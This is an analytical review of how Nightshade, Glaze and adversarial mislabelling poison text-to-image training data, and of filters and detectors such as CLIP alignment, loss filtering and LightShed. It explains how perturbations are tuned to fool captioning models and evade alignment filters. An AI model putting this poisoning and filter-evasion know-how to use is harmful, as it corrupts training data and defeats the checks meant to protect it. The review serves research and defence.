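The training loss measures a generator's error when it uses the caption to help predict the noise in an image's features. If the caption is "dog" but the features resemble a cat's, the caption is a poor guide and the loss should be high. A trainer can run every image-caption pair through a clean generator and drop the pairs with the highest loss.

Against Nightshade, this filter had 73% precision and 47% recall at a 10% false positive rate. Shan and colleagues made 300 poisoned images for each concept, so the filter leaves

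300 × (1 − 0.47) = 159

The 159 poisoned images left after filtering are more than enough for the attack, since 50 give a success rate of at least 70%. Removing the flagged images lowered the success rate by less than 5%. A filter would need a recall above 83% to leave fewer than 50 of the 300 poisoned images.

The filter does force the owner to publish more poisoned images. Without it, about 100 poisoned images are enough against 5,000 clean dog images. At these filtering rates, the trainer loses 500 of the clean images, or a tenth of them. The owner then needs about 90 poisoned images to survive and has to publish about 170, which is 70% more than without the filter.

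Shan and colleagues attribute the low recall to the clean images. Web collections are so varied and noisy that many ordinary pairs also have a high loss. This helps explain why detectors fail. The loss filter relies on the same network that the perturbation targets, so it should register the shift towards the cat, and probably does, but the shift is no larger than the normal variation among clean pairs.

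### Filtering by caption alignment

The caption-matching filter scores each image-caption pair with an alignment model such as CLIP, which turns the image and the caption each into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are.

The filter works well on crude poison, such as unaltered cat pictures paired with captions about dogs. When Shan and colleagues tested it on those pairs, it had 91% precision and 89% recall at a 10% false positive rate. On Nightshade's images, precision fell to 63% and recall to 47%, and removing the flagged images lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%.

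Their explanation is that the perturbation transfers poorly to a network trained for a different task. The alignment model would then still match the picture of a dog to its caption about a dog.

Another experiment in the paper makes this more plausible. The team computed poisoned images on one generator and used 200 of them to train a different one. The attack still succeeded in 72% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of generators. The perturbations carry over between image generators, but much less to a network that matches images with captions.

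But the perturbations do seem to carry over to the filter to some extent. At this false positive rate, flagging images at random would catch 10% of the poison, and the alignment filter caught 47%. If the scores of clean and poisoned pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a recall of 47% means the average poisoned pair scores about 1.2 standard deviations below the average clean one. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for plainly wrong captions. By this estimate, the filter scores a Nightshade image captioned "dog" as about half as mismatched as an ordinary cat picture with that caption.

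Shan and colleagues pooled objects and styles in these figures. An alignment model probably distinguishes dogs from cats better than it distinguishes fantasy art from Impressionism, so the recall for styles alone may be below 47%.

A trainer could run both filters and drop any pair that either one flags. If their errors were independent, about 84 of 300 poisoned images (300 × 0.53²) would get through both, still more than 50, and the trainer would lose 19% of the clean images. *TraceGuard* (2026) combines signals much more extensively.

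### What the precision figures depend on

The loss and alignment filters have the same recall and the same false positive rate. On the same collection they would therefore have the same precision, yet the published figures are 73% and 63%. The difference can only come from the share of poison in the test images, which follows from the formula for precision:

base rate / (1 − base rate) = precision / (1 − precision) × false positive rate / recall

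For the loss filter, the right-hand side is 0.73/0.27 × 0.10/0.47 ≈ 0.58, which gives a base rate of about 37%. The base rate is 27% for the alignment test, as given earlier, and about 53% for the test with plainly wrong captions.

A web collection might have only 1,000 poisoned images in a million. Either filter would then flag 470 of them, along with 99,900 clean ones:

470 / (470 + 99,900) ≈ 0.5%

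The trainer removes about 213 clean images for every poisoned one. A stricter cut-off would not help much. On the bell-curve estimate above, lowering the false positive rate to 1% would reduce recall to about 13%. The filter would then flag about 130 poisoned images and 9,990 clean ones, for a precision of 1.3%.

Knowing which concept to check would help more. If the trainer suspected that someone had poisoned "dog" and screened only the dog pictures, 2% of which were poisoned, precision would rise to almost 9%.

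### Gradient outliers

An image's training gradient describes how the image would change the generator's weights. Poisoned images should push the weights in unusual directions. Shan and colleagues computed the gradients for a dataset with 1% poison and ran a one-class support vector machine on them, the same type of outlier detector that they had tried against Glaze. It caught less than 32% of the poisoned images at a 10% false positive rate. These rates imply that at most about 3% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

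This detector checks each image separately and does not use what the poisoned images have in common. Because the anchors all show typical cats, the poisoned dog pictures should all push the generator towards cats. A test on the whole group of dog pictures, like the spectral signatures that Tran and colleagues used on classifiers, could use this similarity. If 2% of the dog pictures were poisoned, the guarantee for that method would require the clean and poisoned averages to be at least 17 standard deviations apart, although the method can work at smaller distances. Shan and colleagues do not report a group test.

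### Counting how often a concept appears

An owner who adds 300 dog pictures to a collection also adds 300 captions about dogs. A trainer could count the captions for each concept and look for sudden increases.

Shan and colleagues measured how much concept frequencies vary without poisoning by drawing two random sets of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, an open collection of web images with captions, and repeating this ten times. On average, the frequency of more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30% between the two sets. Adding 300 poisoned images changed the frequency by less than 30% for more than 91% of the poisoned concepts. A detector that flags changes above 30% would therefore flag more than 19% of clean concepts but fewer than 9% of poisoned ones.

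A fixed percentage is a poor threshold for an alarm, however. Chance alone can easily change a word's count by 30% if the word appears in ten captions, but hardly ever if it appears in a thousand. If captions were independent draws, two samples with about 1,000 dog captions each would typically differ by about 45, and an increase of 300 would stand out. With 10,000 dog captions in each sample, the typical difference would be about 141, and an increase of 300 would be only about twice that. A trainer who adjusted the threshold to each word's frequency could probably detect the poison for many moderately common words.

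A better argument against counting, from Shan and colleagues, is that the true frequencies change with the news, with fashions and with where the trainer collects images. Counting also misses artists who alter pictures they would have posted anyway, because this doesn't change the number of captions. Even when the count does rise, the trainer learns only which concept to check and still has to find the altered images.

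### Replacing every caption

A trainer can also replace the captions with new ones written by a captioning model. Shan and colleagues did this with BLIP, an open captioning model. Its captions for the poisoned images usually still contained the poisoned concept or a related one, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points.

The Nightshade paper states that defending by recaptioning the training images requires a captioning model that extracts the correct text from poisoned images. If "correct" means what a person sees, BLIP already did this and the poison still worked. BLIP captions a poisoned picture of a dog as "dog", so the generator still learns to connect the word with a cat's features. A captioning model fooled by the perturbation in the same way as the generator would work better, because its caption, "cat", would match those features and the pair would do little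 harm.

A good filter would probably have to compare the caption with the generator's encoding of the image, because a pair is harmful when the two disagree. An alignment model compares the caption with its own encoding of the image, which the perturbation hardly changes. The loss filter does use the generator's encoding, but its comparison is so rough that normal variation among clean pairs hides the disagreement in poisoned ones.

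Shan and colleagues suggest that a trainer might customise an alignment model so that the perturbations do transfer to it. One way would be to train the model to score how well a caption fits Φ(x), the generator's own features, instead of the pixels. A Nightshade image of a dog, captioned as a dog, should then score low because its features lie near those of a cat. Such a model might also flag images computed on other generators, because the attack transfers well between them. The team did not build such a model, and Shan still left the idea to future work in the 2025 dissertation.

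### Attacking the captioning model instead

Recaptioning has become normal practice for reasons unrelated to poisoning. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked up how the makers of 13 well-known image generators had captioned their training data. Three had published nothing on the subject. Of the rest, every generator since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 was trained on captions written by a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and writes text about them.

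The Wu team, which overlaps with Nightshade's, used this captioning step to plant poison, a method they call adversarial mislabelling. The owner starts with a picture of a cat and searches for a perturbation that brings the cat picture's features in the captioning model close to those of a dog picture, changing no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255. The captioning model then describes a dog, so the generator receives an ordinary-looking cat with a wrong caption written by the trainer's own software.

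The table compares three ways to make a generator draw cats for the word "dog".

| Method | What people see | Generator's features | Published caption | Caption after recaptioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly wrong caption | Cat | Cat | "dog" | "cat" |
| Nightshade | Dog | Close to cat | "dog" | "dog" |
| Adversarial mislabelling | Cat | Cat | Any | "dog" |

Recaptioning repairs the plainly wrong caption, makes no difference to Nightshade, and creates the error in adversarial mislabelling.

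Wu and colleagues tested three open captioning models, which mislabelled 71% to 73% of the altered images from one dataset and 89% to 93% of those from another, which had more detailed pictures. The team then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 image-caption pairs. With 125 successfully mislabelled images per concept, the generator drew the wrong thing 88% to 98% of the time, and with 25 it did so 58% of the time. The same images also worked on two larger generators, as expected, because the harm comes from the wrong captions and doesn't depend on the generator's features.

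*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) supports the basic finding. In one of its examples, a small perturbation makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

### Filters against mislabelled images

Wu and colleagues tested four filters, each with its cut-off set to a 5% false positive rate:

| What the filter scores | Share of mislabelled images removed |
|---|---|
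| Image quality | 6% |
| Caption quality | 1% |
| Training loss | 45% |
| Caption alignment | 100% |

The two quality filters did no better than chance, or barely better, because the captions were fluent and detailed but described a different picture. The alignment filter caught every poisoned image because the perturbation targeted the captioning model and had little effect on CLIP. CLIP still encoded the picture as a cat, which did not match a caption that mentioned a dog.

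In both cases the perturbations transfer poorly to CLIP, so its encoding of each image stays close to what a person sees. This lets the filter detect false captions, which is why it succeeded here. It missed half of Nightshade's images because it can't detect a poisoned image whose caption is true and whose features have moved in some other network.

Even if the filter caught every mislabelled image, most of the images it removed would be clean, because mislabelled images are rare. With 1,000 of them in a million, it would remove all 1,000 and 49,950 clean images, a precision of about 2%. A trainer who drops badly aligned pairs anyway might accept this.

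The filter no longer had perfect recall when the attacker knew about it. Wu and colleagues added a term to the search that rewards high CLIP similarity between the altered picture and the false caption, and the filter then removed only 6% of the images. Compressing images as JPEGs before captioning had completely stopped the basic attack, but after they added a step that imitates this compression, 89% of the new images were mislabelled even when compressed. These tests used one captioning model and the four pairs of concepts on which the attack had worked best, so the attack may be weaker on average.

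Nightshade got past the alignment filter without being designed to. Its developers could presumably add a similar term to lower the filter's recall below 47%, and do the same against a customised alignment model if they knew how it worked.

### What stronger defences cost

A trainer can clean every image before captioning it. Wu and colleagues did this with DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generator to remove it. This cut the mislabelling rate for the adapted images to 1.7%. But it also blurred the content of clean images enough to spoil their captions, and the average alignment score fell from 0.31 to 0.24. With the usual cut-off of 0.2, the trainer would have to discard more than a quarter of the dataset. Cleaning 50,000 images took over 26 days on one graphics card, so a million would take about a year and a half.

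Another option is to caption each image with several models, as Nvidia does for its SANA generator, and choose among the captions by alignment score. When Wu and colleagues always took the caption with the highest score, 99% of the adapted images were mislabelled, because the attack had raised the score of the false caption. Choosing more randomly reduced the mislabelled share to 38%, but the poisoned generator still failed 60% of the time.

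Wu and colleagues assume that the owner knows the trainer's filter. In practice the trainer can choose an alignment model after the images are online, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues pointed out for face recognition, and by then the owner can't change the perturbations. But switching to a different model of the same family may not be enough to catch them. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues computed perturbations on eight CLIP-type networks, without access to the captioning model and without optimising the perturbations to pass the filter. Commercial captioning services from Microsoft and Google mislabelled 42% and 45% of these images, and the alignment filter caught only 13%. The eight networks included OpenAI's widely used CLIP models, so the filter may have been one of them or a close relative. A filter built on a quite different network might catch more, but Wu and colleagues did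 not test one.

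## LightShed: a detector trained on the tools' own output

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade against filters that had been given no examples of its images. In *LightShed*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, Hanna Foerster, Sasha Behrouzi and colleagues instead made examples with the public tools and trained a network to pick out the perturbation. Their system, also called LightShed, flagged 99.98% of Nightshade's images and none of the clean ones.

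### Making the examples

Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade and run them on a clean image x. Each tool returns an altered image x + δ, and subtracting x gives the perturbation δ. Each picture therefore provides a clean example, an altered example and the difference between them.

The exact difference δ between an original image and its altered copy gives a network more to learn from than a label does. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained their face-cloak classifier on labels that recorded only whether a tool had altered each photo. For a 512 × 512 color image, a known δ gives the network 786,432 values to match, which show where the perturbation is strong and where it is faint.

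According to Fast Company Middle East, the researchers found consistent patterns in how the tools alter images, and trained their model on clean and poisoned images. The model has to learn from public examples before it can detect poisoned images, although the LightShed project page lists detection as the first step and learning as the second. A trainer only needs to do this learning once for a given set of tools.

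If a tool also resizes a picture or saves it in another format, the network may learn to find those changes, as the LowKey detector may have done. The trainer can avoid this by resizing and saving the clean copies in the same way.

### An autoencoder that leaves the picture out

LightShed's network is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder expands that list into an output the size of the image. Engineers usually train an autoencoder to reproduce its input. The short list can't hold everything, so the network learns to keep the information that most often helps rebuild the training images. Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder work this way.

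LightShed's autoencoder has a different target. As Martin and colleagues describe it, the encoder suppresses the content of the picture and the decoder reconstructs the perturbation. If A stands for the whole network, the ideal result is

A(x + δ) = δ for an altered image, and A(x) = 0 for a clean one

A simple training objective that fits this description would minimise the average of

‖A(x + δ) − δ‖² + ‖A(x)‖²

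The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed perturbation, and the second penalises any output at all on a clean picture.

A single pixel doesn't contain enough information to separate the perturbation from the original image. A value of 130 could be an original 126 raised by 4, or an original 133 lowered by 3. The network has to rely on patterns across many pixels, since neighbouring pixels in a picture tend to be alike and perturbations from one tool tend to share a texture. The better it has learned both patterns, the better it can estimate how much of the 130 comes from the perturbation.

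The estimate of the perturbation, δ̂, can be fairly rough for detection, because it only has to be clearly blank for clean images and clearly not blank for altered ones. Recovering the original picture requires a much closer estimate. LightShed also does this recovery, removing the perturbation so that the picture can be used for training again.

### Entropy as the score

To decide whether δ̂ is blank, the software computes its Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied a set of values is. If a share pᵢ of the pixels has the value i, the entropy in bits is

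H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The table works this out for four possible outputs on a patch of 16 pixels.

| Values in the 16-pixel patch | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 16 zeros | 0 bits |
| 15 zeros and one 1 | 0.34 bits |
| 8 zeros, four 6s and four −6s | 1.5 bits |
| 16 different values | 4 bits |

In the third row, half of the pixels have one value and a quarter have each of the other two, so H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The first two rows show what a good network might output on a clean picture, with or without a stray error. A threshold of 1 bit would pass both and flag the third.

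Martin and colleagues write that LightShed flags an image when the entropy of the network's output exceeds a threshold, which the trainer can learn from data or set by hand. They also write that the system relies on perturbations having lower entropy than the images they alter. Both can be true because a perturbation's entropy lies between that of a photograph and that of a blank output. One colour channel of a photograph can have up to 8 bits of entropy, and a varied photograph comes fairly close to that. A perturbation has less because its changes are small and follow a pattern, and a blank output has none. The regularity helps the network learn the perturbation, and the threshold then only has to separate it from a blank output.

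Entropy does not depend on how large the values are. If the 6s in the third row were 2s, the result would still be 1.5 bits, although the average change would be a third as large. This could make entropy a good score for weak perturbations, since a faint one gets nearly the same score as a strong one unless its values round to zero. Entropy also does not depend on where the values are, so shuffling the pixels would not change it. Any use of the perturbation's spatial pattern therefore has to happen earlier, in the autoencoder.

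### How much the perfect score means

The abstract of *LightShed* gives a true positive rate of 99.98% and a true negative rate of 100% on Nightshade. The University of Cambridge announcement and TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) both call the 99.98% "accuracy", but it is the true positive rate.

The abstract gives rates without counts, but the 99.98% recall implies a minimum number of altered images. With no misses, recall would be 100%. With one miss, the test needs at least about 4,000 altered images for recall to round to 99.98%, and with more misses it needs more. This assumes that recall was calculated once over all the altered images and not, for example, averaged over several runs.

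The number of clean images matters more to a trainer, because clean images far outnumber altered ones in a web collection. A detector that raises no false alarms in a test can still have a small false positive rate. If that rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among n clean images is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the rate.

The next table applies the bound to a million images, 1,000 of them poisoned by Nightshade. At the assumed recall of 99.98%, the detector flags practically all of the poisoned images.

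| Clean images tested without a false alarm | Upper bound on false positive rate | Clean images flagged, at most | Precision, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,997 | 25% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 749 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 77% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 97% |

The second row applies if the test used as many clean images as the minimum number of altered ones. In that case, the trainer would lose at most 749 clean images when removing the 1,000 poisoned ones. The caption-matching filter would discard 99,900 clean images from the same collection and miss more than half of the poisoned ones.

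The bound only holds for clean images like those in the test. A web collection also includes scanned prints, screenshots, photographs with film grain and pictures that someone has sharpened or enlarged with software. Some of these may contain a residue that the autoencoder misidentifies as a perturbation. If 1% of a collection were of one such type and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of those images, this would add about 500 false alarms per million images. A trainer could check for this by running the detector on pictures from before 2023. Neither Glaze nor Nightshade was available then, so every alarm for those tools would be false.

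The base rate of altered pictures is also uncertain. The universities put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million, but downloads are a poor measure of how many altered pictures are online, because some people never use the tool they download and others may run it on a whole portfolio.

### Other tools and processed pictures

The 99.98% applies only to Nightshade. In their abstract, Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed is also effective against Glaze and several other tools, but they give no detection rates for those tools there. Glaze might be harder to detect because a Nightshade perturbation has to move a dog's features close to a cat's, while a Glaze cloak can spoil an imitation by moving an artwork's features only part of the way toward another style. However, artists can choose a high setting in Glaze, which should leave a stronger trace.

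According to the abstract, LightShed also generalises across perturbation techniques, so one model can recognise images from different tools. This could mean that one network can learn several tools at once, so the trainer doesn't need a separate detector for each. The claim would be much stronger if the network also recognised images from a tool that was absent from its training examples. The University of Cambridge's description is more cautious, since it refers to images altered "with known poisoning techniques".

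The entropy threshold can still miss perturbations from an unknown tool. Entropy would register any pattern in δ̂, but only if the autoencoder reproduces the pattern there. If the network learned to treat a texture like the new perturbation's as part of the picture, its output may be nearly blank, and the image passes. Face-cloak detectors trained on Fawkes had high recall on LowKey, but those trained on LowKey did not have high recall on Fawkes.

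Many online pictures have also been compressed or resized, which can weaken a perturbation. Martin and colleagues report that LightShed still reconstructs perturbations well after moderate processing of this kind, and when an artist has used more than one tool on the same image. A trainer can further improve the chance of detection by compressing and resizing the training pairs as websites do.

Compression and rescaling probably weaken detection and protection together. Martin and colleagues note that Glaze keeps some of its effect under compression and moderate rescaling, so part of its perturbation must survive. That part can still mislead a generator, but a detector may also find it. Detection and protection could decline at somewhat different rates, because the detector may rely on fine texture that contributes little to protection.

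The type of artwork may matter too. Martin and colleagues write that, in studies of removal, perturbations separated more cleanly from flat-shaded art than from highly textured art, which tends to mask them. The makers of Glaze warn on their website that its changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. A comic strip is therefore probably easier to screen than a thickly painted landscape. Texture can't have hurt detection much in the Nightshade test, though. If a tenth of the images had been heavily textured and every miss had been among them, recall on that tenth would still have been 99.8%.

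### Why it works where general filters failed

The loss filter missed about half of Nightshade's images because the scores of clean images vary widely. LightShed removes most of the variation between images before it computes a score.

Suppose a picture's content makes its pixel values vary with a standard deviation of 50, and the perturbation has a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 2,500 and 16, so the perturbation accounts for about 0.6% of the total and barely affects a measure of it. If the autoencoder removes 99% of the content's deviation and keeps the perturbation intact, the remaining content has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The perturbation's variance is then 64 times that of the content.

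By the bell-curve estimate used for the caption-matching filter, Nightshade's images scored about 1.2 standard deviations from clean ones. A recall of 99.98% at a false positive rate of 0.075% corresponds to about 6.7 standard deviations. The scores probably don't follow bell curves this far from the average, so the 6.7 figure is only rough.

The network can remove the content so well because it is trained on labelled pairs of the same picture, with and without δ, and learns which differences come from the tool. An outlier detector like the one tested on Glaze instead has to treat every unusual feature, including a new subject or medium, as a possible sign of alteration. The labelled pairs also show where clean and altered images fall on the entropy scale, so the trainer can set the threshold from data.

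Unlike the caption-matching filter, LightShed doesn't depend on whether the perturbation transfers to the detector's own network. Its autoencoder learns what the tools' perturbations look like, so it can detect one without being misled by it.

### The earlier sign from IMPRESS

The reconstruction error that Cao and colleagues used in *IMPRESS*, two years before LightShed, suggested that cloaked art carries a measurable trace. Their method needs no altered examples because it uses the generator's existing encoder and decoder.

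But the error also includes detail that the generator's autoencoder loses from any picture. A clean etching full of fine lines might have an error of 12, a clean flat poster an error of 3, and the same poster with a cloak an error of 8. No single threshold would flag the cloaked poster and pass the etching. LightShed's autoencoder is trained to output nothing for clean pictures, however detailed, so one threshold can work for all three.

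Reconstruction error may still help detect images altered by a tool that the trainer has no examples of. It measures a mismatch caused by attacking the encoder, and a new tool that attacks the same encoder may well cause it too. It is uncertain how reliable this effect is. Martin and colleagues cite follow-up work by Glaze's developers, who argue that IMPRESS is less effective against carefully tuned protection or under realistic assumptions about scraping. Their argument is about removing cloaks, however, and a cloak that is hard to remove may still be easy to detect.

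### What the makers of Glaze and Nightshade say

In The Markup's interview *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023), Shan said the team had designed Nightshade to make poisoned images "very hard to separate" from clean ones. The team's tests with general filters supported this claim, but LightShed's result shows that it doesn't hold against a detector trained on Nightshade's own output.

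The makers had never promised lasting protection. On the Glaze website, they call the tool "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and a necessary first step. They warn that a future algorithm could overcome today's techniques and leave previously protected art vulnerable, citing the paper by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues.

Glaze's makers have replied most fully to an earlier attack, in which other researchers weakened Glaze's cloaks by adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it. On their page about that attack, they describe protection as "an ongoing battle" in which artists will update their tools and cloak their images again when necessary. They also suggest that the researchers underestimated what artists are willing to do. An artist can replace a picture on their own site with a newly cloaked version, but this doesn't protect copies that a trainer has already scraped.

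Shan and colleagues responded to the noise attack with short-term changes in Glaze 2.1. Glaze 2.2, the newest release listed on their home page, seems to have had a different purpose. They describe it as adding support for recent Nvidia graphics cards and announce no change there in response to LightShed.

An update meant to defeat LightShed would have to change the texture of the perturbation, and a trainer could then run the new version to make new pairs. *GLEAN* (2024) offers some evidence that this works for Glaze. It presents a cloak-removal network trained on the output of Glaze 2.1 and reports promising results despite the changes in that version.

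The makers' stronger argument is that the tools deter unlicensed training by making it more expensive. LightShed weakens this argument more for large companies than for small imitators. A company has to generate the examples and train the network only once, and then each picture needs a single pass through it. At 100 pictures a second, a million would take less than three hours. Someone who wants to copy one artist from twenty pictures would have to do the same preparation for a much smaller gain. That person also can't simply download LightShed, because Foerster shares the code only on request and for research.

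Foerster and colleagues present their work as a warning to artists and a reason to build better tools. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers at Darmstadt, calls it "a chance to co-evolve defenses". No company that trains image generators appears to have said publicly that it screens its data with LightShed or a similar detector. Such a company would have little reason to say so, since the tools' makers would then know which kind of detector to design against.

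## What LightShed responds to, measured on tool-made and synthetic perturbations

Designing a perturbation that LightShed misses requires knowing what the network responds to. Martin and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, obtained access to the trained system and studied this in December 2025, leaving the network and its threshold unchanged. They recorded its internal activations on pictures altered with Glaze and Nightshade, then tested it on noise patterns whose texture and strength they could control.

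### Nine pictures in four versions

The team chose nine pictures in different styles and made four versions of each: clean, altered with Glaze, altered with Nightshade, and altered with Nightshade and then Glaze. Both tools ran at their default settings. The team then plotted the features of all 36 images from an intermediate layer of LightShed's encoder using t-SNE, which shows each image as a point on a two-dimensional map.

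The images grouped by picture, not by tool. Within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions were each separate from the others, while the Glaze version overlapped with the version altered by both tools.

In a group of four points, any given pair has a one in six chance of being the closest, so that overlap would mean little if it happened in only one group. The probability of it happening by chance in all nine groups would be about one in ten million. Martin and colleagues call the pattern consistent, so the output of LightShed's encoder probably depends on which tool altered a picture. They attribute the overlap to the order of the tools, with the last one dominating. But they never ran Glaze first, so Glaze may dominate in either order.

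The grouping by content is a little surprising, because LightShed trains its encoder to suppress content. Much of it evidently remains at the layer the team chose. A two-group clustering test on these features would probably separate the pictures by subject. LightShed avoids this problem because it scores the decoder's output instead.

### What a t-SNE map can show

The method first gives every pair of images an affinity. If d(i, j) is the distance between images i and j in latent space, the affinity of j as seen from i is

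p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum covers all images except i. A setting called perplexity determines σᵢ, and so roughly how many neighbours count for each image. The software then moves the points around on the flat map until the affinities there match the originals as closely as possible.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE map can't reliably show how well separated the groups are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the formula by the same factor, which cancels.

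Suppose two versions of one picture lie 1 apart and two different pictures lie 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 109, or distances of about 10.05 and 10.44. The different pictures were three times as far apart as the two versions and are now only 4% farther apart, yet t-SNE can draw the same map before and after the change.

The order of the distances is the same in both cases, so the map is better evidence about which images are neighbours than about how far apart they are. It supports the finding that a Glaze-altered picture lies near the other versions of the same picture. Martin and colleagues repeated the plots with several perplexity settings and starting positions, which guards against an accidental layout but doesn't make the distances on the map more reliable. They also say they measured the distances between points,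 but they don't publish the measurements.

The map also might not show a pattern that would help a trainer. If Glaze moved all nine pictures in the same direction, a straight boundary might separate cloaked from clean images even though the images group by content. t-SNE mainly preserves neighbourhoods, so a direction shared across groups may not appear on the map.

### LightShed's latent space and the generator's

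Martin and colleagues conclude that the tools deform an image's features slightly without moving them to a different meaning. Their map can support this only for LightShed's own encoder. Glaze and Nightshade compute their perturbations against an image generator's feature extractor, and LightShed uses a different network trained for a different task. A Nightshade picture of a dog can be close to its clean original in LightShed's latent space and still be close to a cat in the generator's.

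Peng and colleagues also found that protected photos stayed grouped with their originals in Stable Diffusion's latent space, but they relied on t-SNE too. Qiu and colleagues measured the angle directly and found a considerable shift, but it mostly fell well short of the target.

Protective perturbations can shift images more clearly in other networks. In *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied perturbations meant to stop someone from adapting a generator to a person's face. They compared clean and protected portraits with captions such as "a photo of a person's face" in CLIP's latent space, and found that the protected portraits had moved away from the "person" region. A CLIP-based classifier, which doesn't depend on a two-dimensional plot, also rated the protected portraits more likely to be "noise" than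 "person".

Those perturbations come from a different family of tools, which keep retraining a stand-in generator while computing the perturbation. Nightshade's images, by contrast, got past a CLIP-type filter about half the time. So how far an altered image moves depends on the tool and on the network used to measure it.

### Where in the network the signal appears

LightShed's encoder processes an image in successive layers, each with many channels that respond to different patterns. Martin and colleagues recorded the activations for clean and altered versions of the same picture and subtracted one set from the other. The difference was strongest in the second and third layers, where it came mostly from a small number of channels. In the fourth and fifth layers, many channels hardly responded.

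Layers this early usually respond to edges and local texture, so LightShed probably relies on texture. Dang and colleagues found something similar with "unlearnable" images. The decoder still rebuilds the perturbation even though the deeper layers respond weakly, so the information must reach the decoder through the few active channels or through connections that skip those layers.

The plots that show this come from a single picture, a drawing of a room, and the team judged them largely by eye. The paper is also inconsistent about what produced the strongest activations. The text names Nightshade, while the caption to the plots names Glaze and the two tools combined.

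### Perturbations that follow the picture's own lines

The next analysis used a Fourier transform instead of LightShed. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with a direction and a spacing. Broad shading produces long waves, and fine texture produces short ones. If many edges in a picture run in one direction, the waves that run across them are strong and form a bright spoke in a plot of wave strengths.

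Martin and colleagues converted each picture to grey by averaging its red, green and blue values, computed log(1 + strength) for every wave, and subtracted the clean picture's values from the altered one's. For a computer-rendered hand cloaked with Glaze, the differences formed a star along the same spokes as the hand. A shaded cube and a drawing of a tent gave similar results with both tools.

The logarithm makes the finding more convincing. Suppose a perturbation added 10 to the strength of every wave. A wave of strength 10,000 would change by only 0.001 on the log scale, while one of strength 10 would change by about 0.65. Evenly spread noise should therefore show up between the spokes, where the clean picture is weak. A star along the spokes means the tools put much more of their change there. The team show no such plot for random noise, though it would have been a useful check.

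The limit on visible change is a likely reason for the star, because it allows a larger perturbation where a picture already has edges and texture.

The grey average hides part of the perturbation. For example, it doesn't change if a tool raises a pixel's red value by 6 and lowers its blue value by 6. When the team analysed the colours separately, the differences looked diffuse and speckled, so their statement that none of the tools adds unstructured noise is safest when applied only to brightness. Their results for the longest waves also seem to conflict. In the difference plots for the cube, both tools weaken these waves, but ring-by-ring averages of the same kind of data show them getting stronger.

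A further test adds little. It covers one small window of the clean picture at a time with black and measures the average difference from the altered picture. In a window with pixel values around 200 and a perturbation of around 4, nearly all of the difference comes from the black patch, so the result is mostly a blurred map of the picture's brightness. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that lighting dominates these maps on smooth objects.

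They argue that perturbations tied to a picture's structure are regular and therefore easy for LightShed to reconstruct. Such perturbations could instead be harder to reconstruct, because a change along existing edges could be harder to tell from the edges. The Fourier plots can't show which is right because they contain no detection results.

### The 288 synthetic tests

To vary the perturbation itself, the team laid noise over one clean base picture. They used six kinds of noise:

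- plain Gaussian noise, in which every pixel gets its own random value
- the same noise enlarged two times and four times, which turns single pixels into larger blotches
- noise derived from Glaze, from Nightshade, and from the two tools combined

Before adding the noise, the software multiplied it by a mask that set how much of it came through at each point. The six mask patterns included a uniform one, a gradient and several cloud-like textures, and each came in eight strengths, with average opacity from 0.1 to 0.8. This makes 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 pictures. LightShed flagged a picture when the entropy of its reconstructed perturbation exceeded about 0.07.

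That threshold is low. If entropy is measured in bits, an output already has an entropy of about 0.07 when only one pixel in 120 is nonzero and all the nonzero pixels have the same value.

The first two columns of figures come from Martin and colleagues, and the last converts the percentages into counts out of 48.

| Noise | Average entropy of LightShed's output | Share flagged | Count out of 48 |
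|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 2.418 | 77.1% | 37 |
| Gaussian, enlarged 2× | 0.164 | 41.7% | 20 |
| Gaussian, enlarged 4× | 0.002 | 0% | 0 |
| From Glaze | 0.908 | 50.0% | 24 |
| From Nightshade | 1.271 | 93.8% | 45 |
| From both tools | 2.460 | 100% | 48 |

The mask pattern mattered much less than the kind of noise. LightShed flagged between 52.1% and 64.6% of pictures for each pattern. Strength mattered more when the noise was faint. The share flagged rose from 30.6% at the lowest strength to 72.2% at strengths of 0.5 and 0.6, then fell to 66.7%. Martin and colleagues suggest that very strong noise starts to look like artistic texture, but the fall was only two pictures out of 36, which is too few to need an explanation.

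Average entropy poorly predicts how often LightShed flags a kind of noise. Plain Gaussian noise had nearly twice the average entropy of Nightshade's noise, but LightShed flagged it less often. The 11 unflagged Gaussian pictures had almost no entropy, so the other 37 must have averaged about 3.1. LightShed either missed this noise or reconstructed it as a highly varied pattern.

### Protected pictures or noise on one picture

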